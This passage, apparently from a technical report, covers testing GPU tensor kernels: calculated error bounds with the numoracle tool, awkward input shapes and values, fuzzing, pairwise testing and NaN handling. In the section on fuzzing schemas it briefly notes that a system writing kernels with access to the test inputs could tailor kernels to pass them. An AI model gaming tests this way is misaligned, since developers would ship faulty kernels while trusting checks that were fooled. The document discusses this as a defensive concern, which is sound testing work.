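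A checksum is poor evidence that the kernel's code is correct, because the same code computes the checksum column and the rest of the output. If the kernel skips the last 50 terms of each dot product, it skips them in the checksum too, so the checksum still agrees with the sum of the other columns.

### From one sum to a whole kernel

Most kernels combine sums with divisions, square roots and exponentials, and round several times along the way. Shi's tool numoracle calculates a bound for such a kernel in these steps:

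1. The tester writes the reference and its precision plan as one short program, much like PyTorch code.
2. numoracle runs the program in fp64 on the kernel's inputs. Next to each value v, it records how far a correct kernel's value could be from v.
3. Each operation updates this record. Rounding adds an error of up to about u·|v|, and multiplication by an exact number y multiplies the existing error by |y|. A function such as exp multiplies the error by its slope, and numoracle adds an allowance for the function's curvature and for the inaccuracy of the GPU's version.
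4. At the end, each output element has its own bound B, and numoracle checks that the kernel's output is within B of v.

The record separates fixed errors from random ones. The fixed part, D, covers errors that have a known limit but could all go in the same direction, such as those of the GPU's exponential function. The random part covers ordinary rounding errors, which numoracle assumes have mean zero. For these it stores a worst case W and a statistical scale R. The bound is

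B = D + min(W, λR), with λ = √(2 ln(8N/δ))

where N is the number of output elements in the call. δ limits the probability that numoracle rejects a correct call, under its assumptions, and Shi set it to 10⁻⁶. With a million outputs, λ is 7.7. Making δ a thousand times smaller raises λ only to 8.6, so a very low false alarm rate costs little sensitivity.

In the plan for the forward pass of Liger's RMSNorm, the kernel adds up the squares in fp32, rounds the normalised row to bf16, multiplies it by the weights, and rounds the result to bf16 again. If the tester omitted the first bf16 rounding from the plan, numoracle could reject the correct kernel. Adding a rounding that the kernel doesn't need would widen the bound, and a real fault might pass.

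### One rounding error in 4,096 places

To calculate R, numoracle has to track which errors come from the same rounding. Two independent errors of size a and b combine to √(a² + b²), but if they come from the same rounding they can add up to a + b. Errors share a rounding whenever a kernel rounds a number and then broadcasts it (copies it to many positions).

Shi's example multiplies 4,096 ones by 1 + 3·2⁻⁹ and adds up the results. The exact total is 4,120. The kernel rounds the multiplier to bf16. Neighbouring bf16 numbers just above 1 are 2⁻⁷ apart, so the multiplier becomes 1 + 2⁻⁷, which is 2⁻⁹ too high. Every term has this error, so the total is 4,128, which is 8 too high.

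Rounding a value near 1 to bf16 can introduce an error of up to about 0.0039. If a tool treated the 4,096 errors as independent, it would multiply this limit by √4,096 = 64 and by λ, which is about 5.6 for a single output. The resulting bound is 1.42, so the tool would reject the correct kernel every time.

numoracle records that the kernel copied the rounded number along the axis it later sums over, and adds the errors directly. This gives 4,096 × 0.0039, or about 16.1. The worst case for the fp32 additions contributes another 1.0, for a total bound of 17.1. The actual error of 8 uses a little less than half of it.

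### Checking the stored number

The bound on the final rounding error, u·|v|, can be almost twice the largest error that correct rounding makes. Suppose the exact result is 1.9045 and the kernel stores it in bf16. The neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1.8984 and 1.9063, so a correct kernel stores 1.9063. A faulty kernel that truncates stores 1.8984, an error of 0.0061. The faulty result still passes because the bound is 0.0074.

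numoracle therefore also checks the stored number against an interval. If B⁻ is the bound just before the final rounding, a correct output must lie between the rounded value of v − B⁻ and the rounded value of v + B⁻. When B⁻ is very small, both ends of the interval round to 1.9063 in this example, and the check rejects 1.8984. No symmetric tolerance around v can do the same for every element, because the correct choice depends on where v lies between two representable numbers.

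If B⁻ is at most an eighth of the gap between neighbouring numbers, this check rejects the truncated value for about a quarter or more of all elements. A truncating kernel would almost certainly fail across 100 elements whose positions within the gap are independent. In 2,088 runs where truncating Liger mutants changed the output, the interval check raised detections from 1,670 to 1,997, although the ordinary bound had already detected each mutant at least once.

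### Results on correct and faulty kernels

Shi tested numoracle on 13 Triton operators from Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM, using an A100 and a newer RTX PRO 6000. The tests covered bf16, fp16 and fp32, four shapes per operator, and inputs that included extreme values and rows close to zero. On each GPU, numoracle raised no false alarms in 3,960 runs of correct kernels and 30,000 runs of variants with harmless changes, such as a different block size.

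These runs are good evidence that the precision plans fit the kernels, although Shi had corrected at least one plan during development after it caused false alarms. There are too few runs to confirm a false alarm rate of one in a million. Even if the rate were one in 100,000, 33,960 independent runs would produce no false alarm about 70 percent of the time.

On the RTX PRO 6000, numoracle detected 116 of the 124 mutants, compared with 59 to 83 for the four fixed rules, which included the libraries' own tolerances. The difference was largest for the 11 Liger mutants that truncate their stored results. numoracle detected all of them, and the best fixed rule detected three. It is less sensitive in fp32, where its allowance for the GPU's fast mathematical functions is large compared with rounding errors. It flagged 43 percent of the runs of faulty Liger kernels in fp32 and 85 percent in bf16.

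Fixed tolerances might do better with careful tuning, so Shi tried 400 settings. Some used a separate tolerance for each output, some used different values for atol and rtol, and some added safety factors of up to 16. The table shows the most Liger mutants that any setting detected while keeping false alarms within a given limit on every group of Liger inputs.

| Method | Mutants detected on the main inputs (of 53) | Mutants detected on rows close to zero (of 22) |
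|---|---|---|
| Tuned tolerance, at most 1% false alarms | 31 | 16 |
| Tuned tolerance, at most 10% false alarms | 42 | 20 |
| numoracle, no false alarms observed | 50 | 22 |

The advantage of numoracle was smaller for the other libraries. It detected 25 of the 27 Unsloth mutants, compared with 22 for the best tuned settings with at most 1 percent false alarms. For vLLM, it detected 41 of the 44 mutants, compared with 36 for the best tuned settings under the same limit. With so few mutants, differences of this size could be due to chance.

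A fixed tolerance can also match numoracle if the inputs never change. When Shi chose the best tolerance for each operator and dtype after seeing all the main runs and mutants, the tolerances detected 52 of the 53 Liger mutants without a false alarm. But the same tolerances rejected 70 percent of correct runs on rows close to zero. A project that always tests the same few inputs may gain little from calculated bounds. They are more useful for generated kernels, where testers want to try many kinds of input and can't retune the tolerance for each one.

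### Replaying repaired bugs

Mutants may not resemble programmers' mistakes, so Shi also ran versions of Liger and Unsloth kernels from before and after a fix. An input counts as a detection if the faulty version fails on it and the fixed version passes. The comparison in the last two columns is a tolerance that Shi calibrated beforehand on separate normal inputs, using an fp64 reference.

| Pull request | Fault | Detected by numoracle | Detected by the tolerance | Repaired version rejected by the tolerance |
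|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liger 92 | RMSNorm converts to fp32 at the wrong points | 149 of 160 | 91 | 16 |
| Liger 1329 | Cross-entropy stores a gradient in low precision too early | 49 of 80 | 39 | 1 |
| Liger 1433 | Matrix product stays in the input's low precision | 128 of 200 | 65 | 82 |
| Liger 1498 | LayerNorm saves its row statistics in low precision | 40 of 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Unsloth 10616 | Cross-entropy fails to restore the mask on padding | 120 of 120 | 118 | 2 |
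| Unsloth 10617 | RMSNorm gradient is wrong for some memory layouts | 440 of 560 | 424 | 21 |

numoracle rejected none of the repaired versions. It missed only the GEGLU change described earlier, which was about parity. On vLLM's first Mamba2 bug, it rejected the faulty kernel in all 120 runs.

The cross-entropy fault in pull request 1329 shows why detection depends on the input. For the correct class, the gradient is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. If p is 0.999 and the kernel rounds it to bf16 before subtracting, p becomes 1 and the gradient becomes 0 instead of −0.001. When p is 0.3, the same early rounding has little effect on the gradient. numoracle detected the fault on all 40 inputs where the model was confident, but on only 9 of the other 40.

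Liger's pre-repair tests also missed most of these faults. Of the four projects' tests that Shi replayed, only the one for 1329 detected a fault, again on confident predictions.

The checks are fairly quick to run. A Liger kernel took about 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds for its forward and backward passes, and checking the outputs took 5 to 14 milliseconds, a median of 83 times the kernel's run time. With the fp64 reference included, the median was 21 milliseconds. Writing a correct precision plan takes longer. The Liger references are 10 to 29 lines long, but the one for Mamba2 is 145 lines with its helper functions.

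### How much depends on random rounding

The false alarm limit of 10⁻⁶ assumes that each rounding error has mean zero, given the errors before it. Connolly, Higham and Mary prove this in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* for hardware that rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on the distance to each neighbouring representable number. Most kernels instead round to the nearest one. Their errors on a given input are fixed, so repeating the test on that input gives the same result.

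numoracle has a fixed-input mode that drops the zero-mean assumption and uses the worst case W everywhere. In Shi's tests this mode also detected 116 mutants, though on fewer of their runs. For Liger, the share of runs with changed outputs that it flagged fell from 93.4 to 89.7 percent. The bounds hardly change because the final rounding to bf16 or fp16 is usually the largest error in these kernels, and averaging can't reduce a single rounding.

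For such kernels, a tester could use the fixed-input mode and avoid the debate about random errors. Longer calculations lose more sensitivity because the worst-case bounds are 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide for matrix products in 4-bit and 8-bit formats, and 4.4 times as wide for cross-entropy. In the replay of pull request 1329, the fixed-input mode missed all 20 confident fp16 inputs that the normal mode detected.

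### Tensor cores that truncate

Tensor cores violate the zero-mean assumption because they truncate low bits when they align products. *Hawkeye* (2026) shows this with dot products that align a tiny number with numbers of magnitude 1. The hardware discarded the extra bits even where rounding to nearest would have rounded up. If all the products are positive, every truncation lowers the total, so the errors accumulate.

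Truncating each term before adding can give a different result from rounding the finished sum towards zero. For example, 1 − 2⁻³⁰ is slightly below 1, so rounding it towards zero gives the fp32 number just below 1. If the tensor core drops the 2⁻³⁰ before subtracting, it returns 1, which is too high. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) tested tensor cores with inputs that distinguish between rounding modes and found that the cores follow none of the IEEE 754 modes, including rounding towards zero.

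numoracle therefore puts the whole error of a tensor-core sum into the fixed part D. For K products in groups of b, it adds

(K + 2⌈K/b⌉) · 2u · (sum of the terms' magnitudes)

This allows for one cut per product and two more per group. For K = 4,096 and b = 16, the factor is 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, about 24 times the random bound for λ = 6. This is still small compared with the bf16 rounding of the output, unless the terms nearly cancel.

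The group size, b, depends on the GPU, so Shi measures it in a calibration step that takes less than a minute. The measurements fitted b = 16 on the RTX PRO 6000 and b = 8 on the A100. The A100 value agrees with what Khattak and Mikaitis found for fp16. Smaller groups mean more cuts and a wider bound, and on the A100 numoracle detected the fault in Liger's pull request 1433 on only 86 of 200 inputs, down from 128.

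The same step compares the GPU's mathematical functions with fp64 on about four million inputs each. All the errors stayed within their allowances, reaching at most 80 percent of the limit. But calibration can miss larger errors on inputs it doesn't try. Shi later built a test with one large product and many tiny ones, and the error on the A100 reached 1.97 times an earlier version of the tensor-core allowance. The current formula gives a large enough allowance for all 240 configurations of that test. Khattak and Mikaitis's software models of the tensor cores in both GPUs might make a smaller allowance possible.

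Shi also repaired several rules of the calculation after reviews found cases where a correct implementation could exceed its bound. Most of the main results predate the last repairs. Shi reran the LayerNorm and Mamba2 tests and three of the old bugs with the final version, and all 10,290 correct runs and harmless variants per GPU passed.

### Inputs without a verdict

Sometimes numoracle can't calculate a finite bound and returns "inconclusive". Suppose the correct output is 65,000 in fp16 and the bound is 600. A correct kernel could then reach 65,600, which is above the largest fp16 number, so numoracle can't rule out an overflow.

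Shi also tested numoracle on inputs unlike those in the main tests, such as numbers spread over six orders of magnitude or rows with a large common offset. The first version raised no false alarm in 17,016 runs per GPU, while the tuned tolerances rejected 29 to 30 percent of correct runs on these two kinds of input. The final version checks for overflow more strictly and gave no verdict on 634 of the 17,016 runs (3.7 percent), all from fp16 activation functions with very large outputs. An inconclusive result is safer than a wrong one, but if an automated system counts it as a pass, a faulty kernel can get through on those inputs.

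### Faults within the legal range

However accurate the bound is, a check that accepts every correct result must also accept a faulty kernel's result if a correct kernel could have returned it for the same input. The bf16 accumulator returns such a result on a row of 257 ones, so only a different input can expose the fault.

numoracle's eight misses had several causes. One mutant of Unsloth's rotary embeddings was closer to the fp64 result than the original kernel, so it is hard to call it a fault in accuracy. Three vLLM mutants had the same largest error as the correct kernel. Two of these truncate their results, and in 95 to 97 percent of runs their outputs were biased towards zero, so a test that combined many runs might detect them.

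Three other mutants put the small constant ε in RMSNorm or LayerNorm in the wrong place. On ordinary inputs, the effect was visible only in fp32, where the largest errors were typically 5 to 13 times those of the correct kernels. PyTorch's `assert_close` defaults caught the mutants on some of these inputs, but numoracle missed them because its allowance for error in the GPU's mathematical functions was too wide. It did detect all three on rows whose mean square or variance was close to ε.

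## Choosing the test inputs: shapes, number formats, values and fuzzing

Many wrong kernels return the right answer for most inputs. A tester finds the fault only by trying an input that triggers it, such as a tensor with a certain row length, a certain number format, or an unusual memory layout.

### Sizes and layouts

With the wrong mask value described earlier, a softmax kernel's error depends on the row length, because each padding position in the last block that holds 0 instead of −∞ adds 1 to the denominator.

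Suppose the block has 256 places and the row is (1, 2, 3). The correct denominator is e + e² + e³ ≈ 30.2, but the faulty kernel also adds 1 for each of the 253 unused places and gets 283.2.

| Input | Correct output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.071 |

Most softmax kernels first subtract the row's maximum, but this doesn't change the outputs, because it shrinks the true terms and the false ones that come from spare places by the same factor. The same kernel is correct on a row of 256 numbers, which leaves no spare places.

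Some awkward lengths expose the fault much better than others. With 255 standard normal numbers, one false term is added to a denominator of about 420, so the outputs are only 0.24 percent too low and pass a tolerance of 10⁻². With 257 numbers, the row needs a second block, which has 255 unused places, and the outputs are 38 percent too low. The values also matter. The row (8, 9, 10) has the same softmax as (1, 2, 3), but its denominator is about 33,100, so 253 extra terms lower the outputs by only 0.8 percent.

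Tests at some input sizes also fail to catch a grid size that was rounded down, as in the textbook matrix multiplication. With blocks of 256, the kernel processes all of a 1,024-element input but skips the last 232 elements of a 1,000-element input.

Other faults appear only with large inputs. *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes several in the compilers of Triton and similar languages. PyTorch's compiler once assigned the product of batch size and number of heads to a grid axis that CUDA limits to 65,535, so a batch of 22,720 with three heads failed to launch. Triton computed an index in signed 32-bit arithmetic, which overflows above 2,147,483,647. Even KernelBench's softmax matrix, with 1.6 billion elements, is too small to trigger this overflow. In NVIDIA's Warp framework, a loop contained `return`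 where it needed `continue`. This is harmless when each thread has one item to process, but when there are more items than threads, a thread that reaches the `return` skips its remaining items.

Memory layout can also trigger a fault. PyTorch stores a tensor as a flat run of numbers plus its strides, the distances in memory between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns. Transposing a matrix swaps the strides and leaves the data in place. If a matrix has rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), its transpose has rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), but the memory still holds 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. A row-sum kernel that assumes each row is contiguous (stored in adjacent places) reads (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and returns 3, 7 and 11 instead of 5, 7 and 9. Freshly generated random tensors are contiguous, so a test that uses only these can't reveal the fault.

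### Number formats

The same code can be correct in one format and wrong in another. An RMSNorm kernel that squares its inputs in fp16 overflows at 256, because 256² is 65,536 and the largest finite fp16 value is 65,504. The mean square becomes infinite and the whole row of outputs becomes 0. In bf16 the same code doesn't overflow, but it rounds every square to 8 significant bits. A test in fp32 reveals neither problem.

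Some conversions are exact only for ordinary inputs. If a kernel converts bf16 data to fp16, numbers near 1 keep their exact values, because fp16 has more significand bits. But 100,000 becomes infinity and 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.

*An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju et al., 2025) includes a PyTorch case in which a harmless-looking fp16 input of 10⁻⁴ produced a NaN. The program computed the gradient of the 3-norm, (Σ|xᵢ|³)^(1/3). For a single positive number, the norm is the number itself, so the gradient should be 1. The general formula for the gradient, x|x| divided by the norm squared, gives 10⁻⁸/10⁻⁸ here. Both values round to 0 in fp16 because its smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the NaN probably came from dividing 0 by 0.

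Testers should also call functions with arguments in different number formats from each other. CuPy, a GPU counterpart of the NumPy library, convolved a 64-bit integer array containing 257 with an 8-bit array containing 1 and returned 1 instead of 257. It did the arithmetic in the 8-bit format, where 257 wraps around to 1.

### Values that hide a fault

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a machine-written kernel with a bug that ordinary random inputs almost never reveal. The kernel is for a KernelBench Level 2 task that computes a convolution, takes the smallest value across 16 channels, sums 64 of these minimums down each column, applies GELU and adds a bias. The kernel's summation loop stops one step early, so its sum includes only half the column.

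With the default inputs, most of the minimums lie between −0.4 and −0.1. Half a column adds up to between −10 and −4, the full column adds up to about twice that, and GELU turns both sums into almost exactly 0. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the two programs never differed by more than 0.0005. Adding 1 to every convolution output would expose the fault, because the full and half sums would then be about 49 and 25, and GELU leaves large positive numbers unchanged.

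This kernel belongs to a public set of 6,988 machine-written kernels that passed KernelBench's check. Biberstein and colleagues used a solver to search for inputs on which each kernel's output differs from the reference's, and found such inputs for 600 kernels (8.6 percent). That is close to the rough 8 percent estimate derived from Du and colleagues' miss rate, although some of the 600 may be wrong only for values no user would supply.

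Standard normal inputs can also hide a missing square root in RMSNorm. The mean square of a long row of such numbers is close to 1, and 1 is its own square root. For a row of a million numbers, the faulty outputs are typically off by less than 0.1 percent. Inputs uniform between −10 and 10 have a mean square of about 33, which makes the faulty outputs 5.8 times too small.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a row and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ is the standard deviation and ε is usually 10⁻⁵. Suppose a kernel divides by σ + ε instead. For an element one standard deviation above the mean, the two versions return:

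| σ | Correct output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999995 | 0.999990 |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 0.990 |
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.500 |

On ordinary rows, every element passes a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ despite the fault. Under the stricter `assert_close` defaults for fp32, only elements within about 2.7 standard deviations of the mean pass, so a row of several hundred normally distributed numbers would usually reveal the fault. A constant row doesn't help, because both versions return 0. The error is large only when the row varies slightly, with a variance around ε or smaller.

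Large offsets expose two other common mistakes. One is a softmax kernel that doesn't subtract the maximum, which overflows in fp32 once an input exceeds about 88.7. Inputs between −10 and 10 don't trigger the overflow, but adding 100 to each of them does. The other mistake is to compute the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For an fp32 row that alternates between 9,999 and 10,001, the two terms are 100,000,001 and 100,000,000, so the variance is 1. Neighbouring fp32 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so both terms round to 100,000,000 and the computed variance is 0. LayerNorm then returns about ±316 instead of ±1. Subtracting the mean before squaring avoids this.

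A few unusually large values help to test quantisation. Suppose a kernel should compute a separate scale factor for each row but uses the first row's scale for every row. If the rows are long and their values are normally distributed, the largest value is similar in each row, so the result is nearly right. Multiplying a later row by 50 exposes the bug because its values are then too large for the first row's scale.

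Very small values can matter too. Numbers below a format's smallest normal value, called subnormal or denormal, have fewer significant digits, and some compiler settings replace them with 0. In fp32 this changes a number by less than 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, which is too small for an absolute tolerance check to detect. But if a kernel divides a row by its largest value, and that value is 10⁻⁴⁰, the kernel then computes 0/0.

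### Generating cases from a schema

Fuzzing means testing on many automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer for tensor kernels needs a schema, a description of the shapes that the operation accepts. It can then work as follows:

1. The tester declares the shapes using shared dimensions. For a matrix product, A is M × K and B is K × N.
2. The tester lists ordinary and awkward sizes for each dimension, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025.
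3. Starting from a stored seed, the fuzzer draws one size per dimension, then a number format, a memory layout and the values.
4. It runs the kernel and the reference on these tensors and compares the outputs.
5. If the kernel fails, the fuzzer shrinks the case by trying smaller sizes one at a time and keeping each change that still makes the kernel fail.
6. It saves the seed and the inputs so that a developer can replay the failure.

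Sarkar's tool, gpuemu, works broadly this way. It shrank one softmax failure to a tensor of shape 1 × 1 × 3, which a developer can check by hand. Replaying a stored failure reproduced the verdict exactly. The tool's Python client makes every tensor contiguous before passing it to the kernel, so Sarkar's experiments did not test other memory layouts.

Most random test cases are invalid unless the fuzzer gives the same size to dimensions that must match. If it drew each dimension independently from five sizes, the inner dimensions of a matrix product would match in one case out of five. In attention, the queries are M × D and the keys and values are both N × D, so three pairs of dimensions must match and only one case in 125 would be valid. Researchers who fuzz whole libraries therefore report a validity ratio, the share of generated inputs that a function accepts, as in *Evaluating the Effectiveness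 of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025). *TENSURE* (2026) keeps shared dimensions consistent when it generates inputs for sparse-tensor compilers.

The schema should also exclude sizes that the kernel isn't specified to support, provided that the kernel rejects them instead of returning a result. If the system writing the kernels has access to the test inputs, it can tailor a kernel to them, which is why *KernelBench-Verified* hides some of its input distributions.

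### Sarkar's comparison of seven strategies

Sarkar's tests caught all 10 planted faults and passed all 16 correct kernels. They ran 30 random cases per kernel and number format and rejected a kernel if any case failed, so these totals don't show how widely failure rates varied between kinds of input. The Triton softmax kernel with the wrong mask value failed 13 of 30 random cases, 6 of 10 cases with awkward sizes, and none of 10 with ordinary sizes.

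The sizes probably explain this pattern. Triton kernels often use the smallest power of two that holds the row as their block size. If this one does, rows of length 1 and 256 leave no spare places in the block. A row of 1,025 leaves 1,023 spare places, but with inputs between −10 and 10 they change the denominator by only 0.1 percent. The failures would then come from lengths 3 and 7, which are two of the five sizes in Sarkar's example list, and that fits 13 failures in 30. It would also explain why the fuzzer shrank the failure to length 3 rather than 1.

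*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compares seven ways of drawing inputs for the same kernels. Each method was tested with eight cases per kernel, so its percentages are out of 80 cases for faulty kernels and 128 for correct ones.

| Inputs | Faulty cases detected | Correct cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sizes (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
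| Mixed sizes, fp32 only | 74% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, fp16 only | 74% | 2% |
| Awkward sizes (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 5% of values NaN, infinite or 0 | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed sizes, values from tiny to infinite or NaN | 99% | 94% |

The bottom two strategies reject most correct kernels because the tool counts any NaN in the output as a failure, even when the reference returns the same NaN. The same rule also fails faulty kernels, so 94 and 99 percent are poor measures of how well these inputs expose the actual faults.

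Sarkar recommends awkward sizes as the standard test. Compared with mixed sizes, they raised detection of the two softmax faults from 5 to 13 of 16 cases, but lowered detection of attention without its scale factor from 4 to 2 of 8. By subtraction from the totals, detection of a faulty flash-attention kernel also fell, from 3 to 1 of 8. The first drop may occur because attention divides its scores by √D, which changes nothing when D is 1. The second may occur because flash attention processes the keys in tiles and must rescale its running total when a later tile contains a larger score. The planted fault omits this rescaling, so it can't appear when there is only one tile. A mixture of sizes below, at and well above the tile size therefore seems safer than small sizes alone.

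With only eight cases per kernel, the gap between 71 and 78 percent is five cases. Running more cases from the mixed strategy would also make up for its lower rate. If a fault appears in 3 of 8 random cases, eight more cases will miss it only about 2 percent of the time.

### Which fixed-shape check passed a doubled GELU?

Sarkar reports that a conventional fixed-shape check caught none of the planted faults. This is hard to believe for some of them, such as GELU without its factor of 0.5, which returns exactly twice the right value (3.91 instead of 1.95 at x = 2). Even at a tolerance of 10⁻², this faulty kernel would pass only if every input were within about 0.02 of zero or below about −2.7.

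Sarkar describes the check only as "allclose-style", without giving its shapes or tolerances, and explains that the tolerance was larger than the error. But in Sarkar's later comparison, every strategy, including ordinary sizes, caught the wrong GELU in all its cases. The published details therefore don't show which check this kernel passed, and a fixed shape alone can't explain why it passed. The same doubt applies to the wrong LeakyReLU slope and the wrong SiLU formula. The RMSNorm kernel with the missing square root could have passed, but only on inputs whose mean square is near 1.

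The softmax results are more reliable because the comparison of strategies did run those kernels on ordinary sizes and detected neither fault. However, the author planted every fault, basing them on mistakes documented in the literature, so the experiments measure which of these faults an input strategy can reveal, not how often language models make them.

### Bugs that developers reported

Two collections of GitHub reports give a broader picture. Rathnasuriya and colleagues examined 906 reports from 2020 to 2024 for their study of numerical bugs and classified 397 by cause:

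| Cause | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unsupported or mishandled number format | 143 |
| Missing or incorrect operator | 94 |
| NaN or infinity | 48 |
| Rounding or approximation | 34 |
| Conversion between formats | 32 |
| Overflow or underflow | 31 |
| Specific GPU models | 15 |

Of the bugs, 179 produced wrong results, 181 produced error messages, and the other 37 caused poor speed. So nearly half could be found only by checking the output. Format problems are by far the largest group, which is a good reason to test every format a kernel is supposed to support.

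Developers mostly found such bugs by altering inputs at random. Rathnasuriya and colleagues automated this with GPU-NBDetect, a tool that flips individual bits of a number or adds to or subtracts from its exponent and significand. Flipping one exponent bit of the fp32 number 1 can produce 0.5 or 2⁻⁶⁴, while flipping the last significand bit produces the next number up. The tool can therefore produce extreme values as easily as tiny changes.

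The tool reported 226 bugs in 186 mathematical functions, of which developers confirmed 60. Some of the others are doubtful. It counts any difference above 10⁻⁷ between the GPU and the CPU as a rounding bug, although neighbouring fp32 numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. NVIDIA's developers replied that the results were within the documented accuracy. One reported overflow is cosh(36,864), which is far too large for fp32 or fp64, so infinity is the correct result.

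The 2026 collection contains 301 compiler bugs from eight frameworks, including Triton. In these cases, the compiler turned valid kernel source code into a program that crashed, ran badly or returned wrong numbers. Rathnasuriya and colleagues attribute 147 of the bugs to number types and operators and 58 to memory, including 35 with wrong index or stride calculations. Of the 301 bugs, 175 caused crashes and 109 produced incorrect results. Because the compiler can introduce a fault, testers should repeat the tests after a compiler upgrade even if the kernel hasn't changed.

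Only 10 of the 301 bugs involved incorrect masks or loop guards, whereas 101 of the 352 revisions the GEAK agent made to its own kernels repaired masks. The two counts measure different things, but they suggest that wrong masks come mainly from whoever writes the kernel. Both bug collections include only reports with a known fix, so they omit silent errors that nobody noticed.

For a tile size of 32, Rathnasuriya and colleagues suggest testing sizes 31, 32 and 33, along with prime numbers. They also recommend testing transposed tensors and views that skip elements or start partway through a larger tensor. One of their checks needs no reference. The tester pads an input with neutral values up to a full tile, runs the kernel, removes the padding from the output and compares the result with the output for the original input. Padding (1, 2, 3) with −∞ would make the faulty softmax kernel return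 the right values, and the mismatch with the unpadded run would reveal the fault.

### What fuzzers for deep-learning libraries miss

Fuzzers for libraries such as PyTorch have found many bugs. FreeFuzz, from *Free Lunch for Testing* (2022), collects example calls from documentation, tests and published models, then changes their arguments. It covered 1,158 functions and found 49 bugs. DeepREL, from *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference* (2022), passes the inputs of one function to related functions and compares the results. It found 162 bugs.

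These counts don't show how many bugs the fuzzers missed. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang, 2023) measured this by running FreeFuzz, DeepREL and a third fuzzer, DocTer, on versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow that contained 627 known bugs in total. The fuzzers could test the affected function for only 257 of the bugs, and together they found 22 of those, or 8.6 percent. The 6.5 percent mentioned earlier also draws on a later extension of this study.

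When Shiri Harzevili and colleagues added a simple generator of boundary values and unusual data types to existing fuzzers, each fuzzer found 12 to 14 bugs that it had missed before. *History Driven Fuzzing for Deep Learning Libraries* (2025) identifies another weakness in fuzzers, which often ignore the relationships between a function's arguments.

Some fuzzers miss wrong results even when their inputs trigger them. DocTer checks only for crashes, and FreeFuzz by default ignores differences below 10⁻². The benchmark's percentages cover security and performance bugs as well as wrong results.

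### Limiting the number of combinations

Testing every combination quickly becomes too expensive. Suppose a tester wants to check a matrix product with

- seven sizes for each of M, K and N (1, 3, 31, 32, 33, 256 and 1,025)
- three number formats
- four memory layouts for each of the two matrices
- six kinds of values

This gives 7³ × 3 × 4² × 6 = 98,784 cases. They take 35 minutes at 21 milliseconds each, the median time that Shi measured for checking a Liger kernel. Attention has three input tensors and, with batch and heads, five dimensions, so the same choices give 19.4 million cases, which take nearly five days for one candidate kernel.

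The alternative that needs the fewest tests is to start from one ordinary case and change one setting at a time. For the matrix product this takes 32 cases. But this misses faults that appear only when two settings are combined, such as an overflow that occurs only with large values in fp16.

Pairwise testing covers these faults by making sure that every two settings of different factors occur together in at least one case. The matrix product has seven factors (three sizes, the format, two layouts and the kind of values), and none has more than seven settings. This short program therefore covers all pairs in 49 cases:

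```
for a in range(7):
    for b in range(7):
        case = [(a + k*b) % 7 for k in range(7)]
```

Each number in `case` selects the setting of one factor. If a factor has fewer than seven settings, some numbers select the same setting. Because 7 is prime, the numbers for any two factors determine a and b uniquely, so each of the 49 possible pairs of numbers occurs exactly once. No smaller set of cases can cover all pairs of settings, since M and K alone have 49 combinations of sizes.

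Pairwise testing can still miss a fault that appears only when three settings combine. The 49 cases cover only a seventh of the 343 combinations of M, K and N. vLLM's first Mamba2 bug required three conditions: a sequence with a stored initial state, a starting point inside a chunk, and a chunk longer than one tile. Running all eight combinations of these conditions takes little compute, but a tester who doesn't know they matter has to rely on additional random cases to hit the right one.

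## Checks that need no tolerance

All the comparisons so far have to allow for rounding, so they can miss small faults. A tester can check other properties exactly, such as whether a kernel returns a NaN where the reference does and whether it leaves its input unchanged, so nobody can blame a failure on the tolerance.

### How a maximum hides a NaN

GPUs return NaN ("not a number") for calculations with no meaningful result, such as 0/0 or ∞ − ∞. Nearly all arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so a bad value early in a network usually reaches the loss, where a developer sees it.

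A comparison can stop it on the way. Asking whether a NaN is larger or smaller than a number always gives "false", so these two versions of ReLU agree on every number but differ on NaN:

```
y = x if x > 0 else 0    # NaN becomes 0
y = 0 if x < 0 else x    # NaN stays NaN
```

Like the first version, the obvious way to write ReLU, max(x, 0), often returns 0 when x is NaN. NVIDIA's *__nv_fmaxf* describes an fp32 maximum that treats a NaN as missing data and returns the other argument. Triton's `maximum` function has an option to pass NaNs on, but it is off by default. Li, Laguna and colleagues (2023) point out in *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX* that the 2008 version of IEEE 754, which NVIDIA follows, allows a maximum to drop NaNs. PyTorch's own ReLU, however, returns NaN when x is NaN. PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code, so PyTorch's *[inductor] Fix nan-handling of max and min reductions*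 had to replace Triton's minimum and maximum functions with versions that keep NaNs.

Suppose some fp16 values in a layer overflow, and a subtraction turns the infinities into NaNs. If the next kernel is a ReLU that returns 0 for NaN, the loss stays finite and training continues with part of the layer outputting zeros. Code for fp16 training normally skips an update when the gradients contain a NaN or an infinity, but here they may contain neither.

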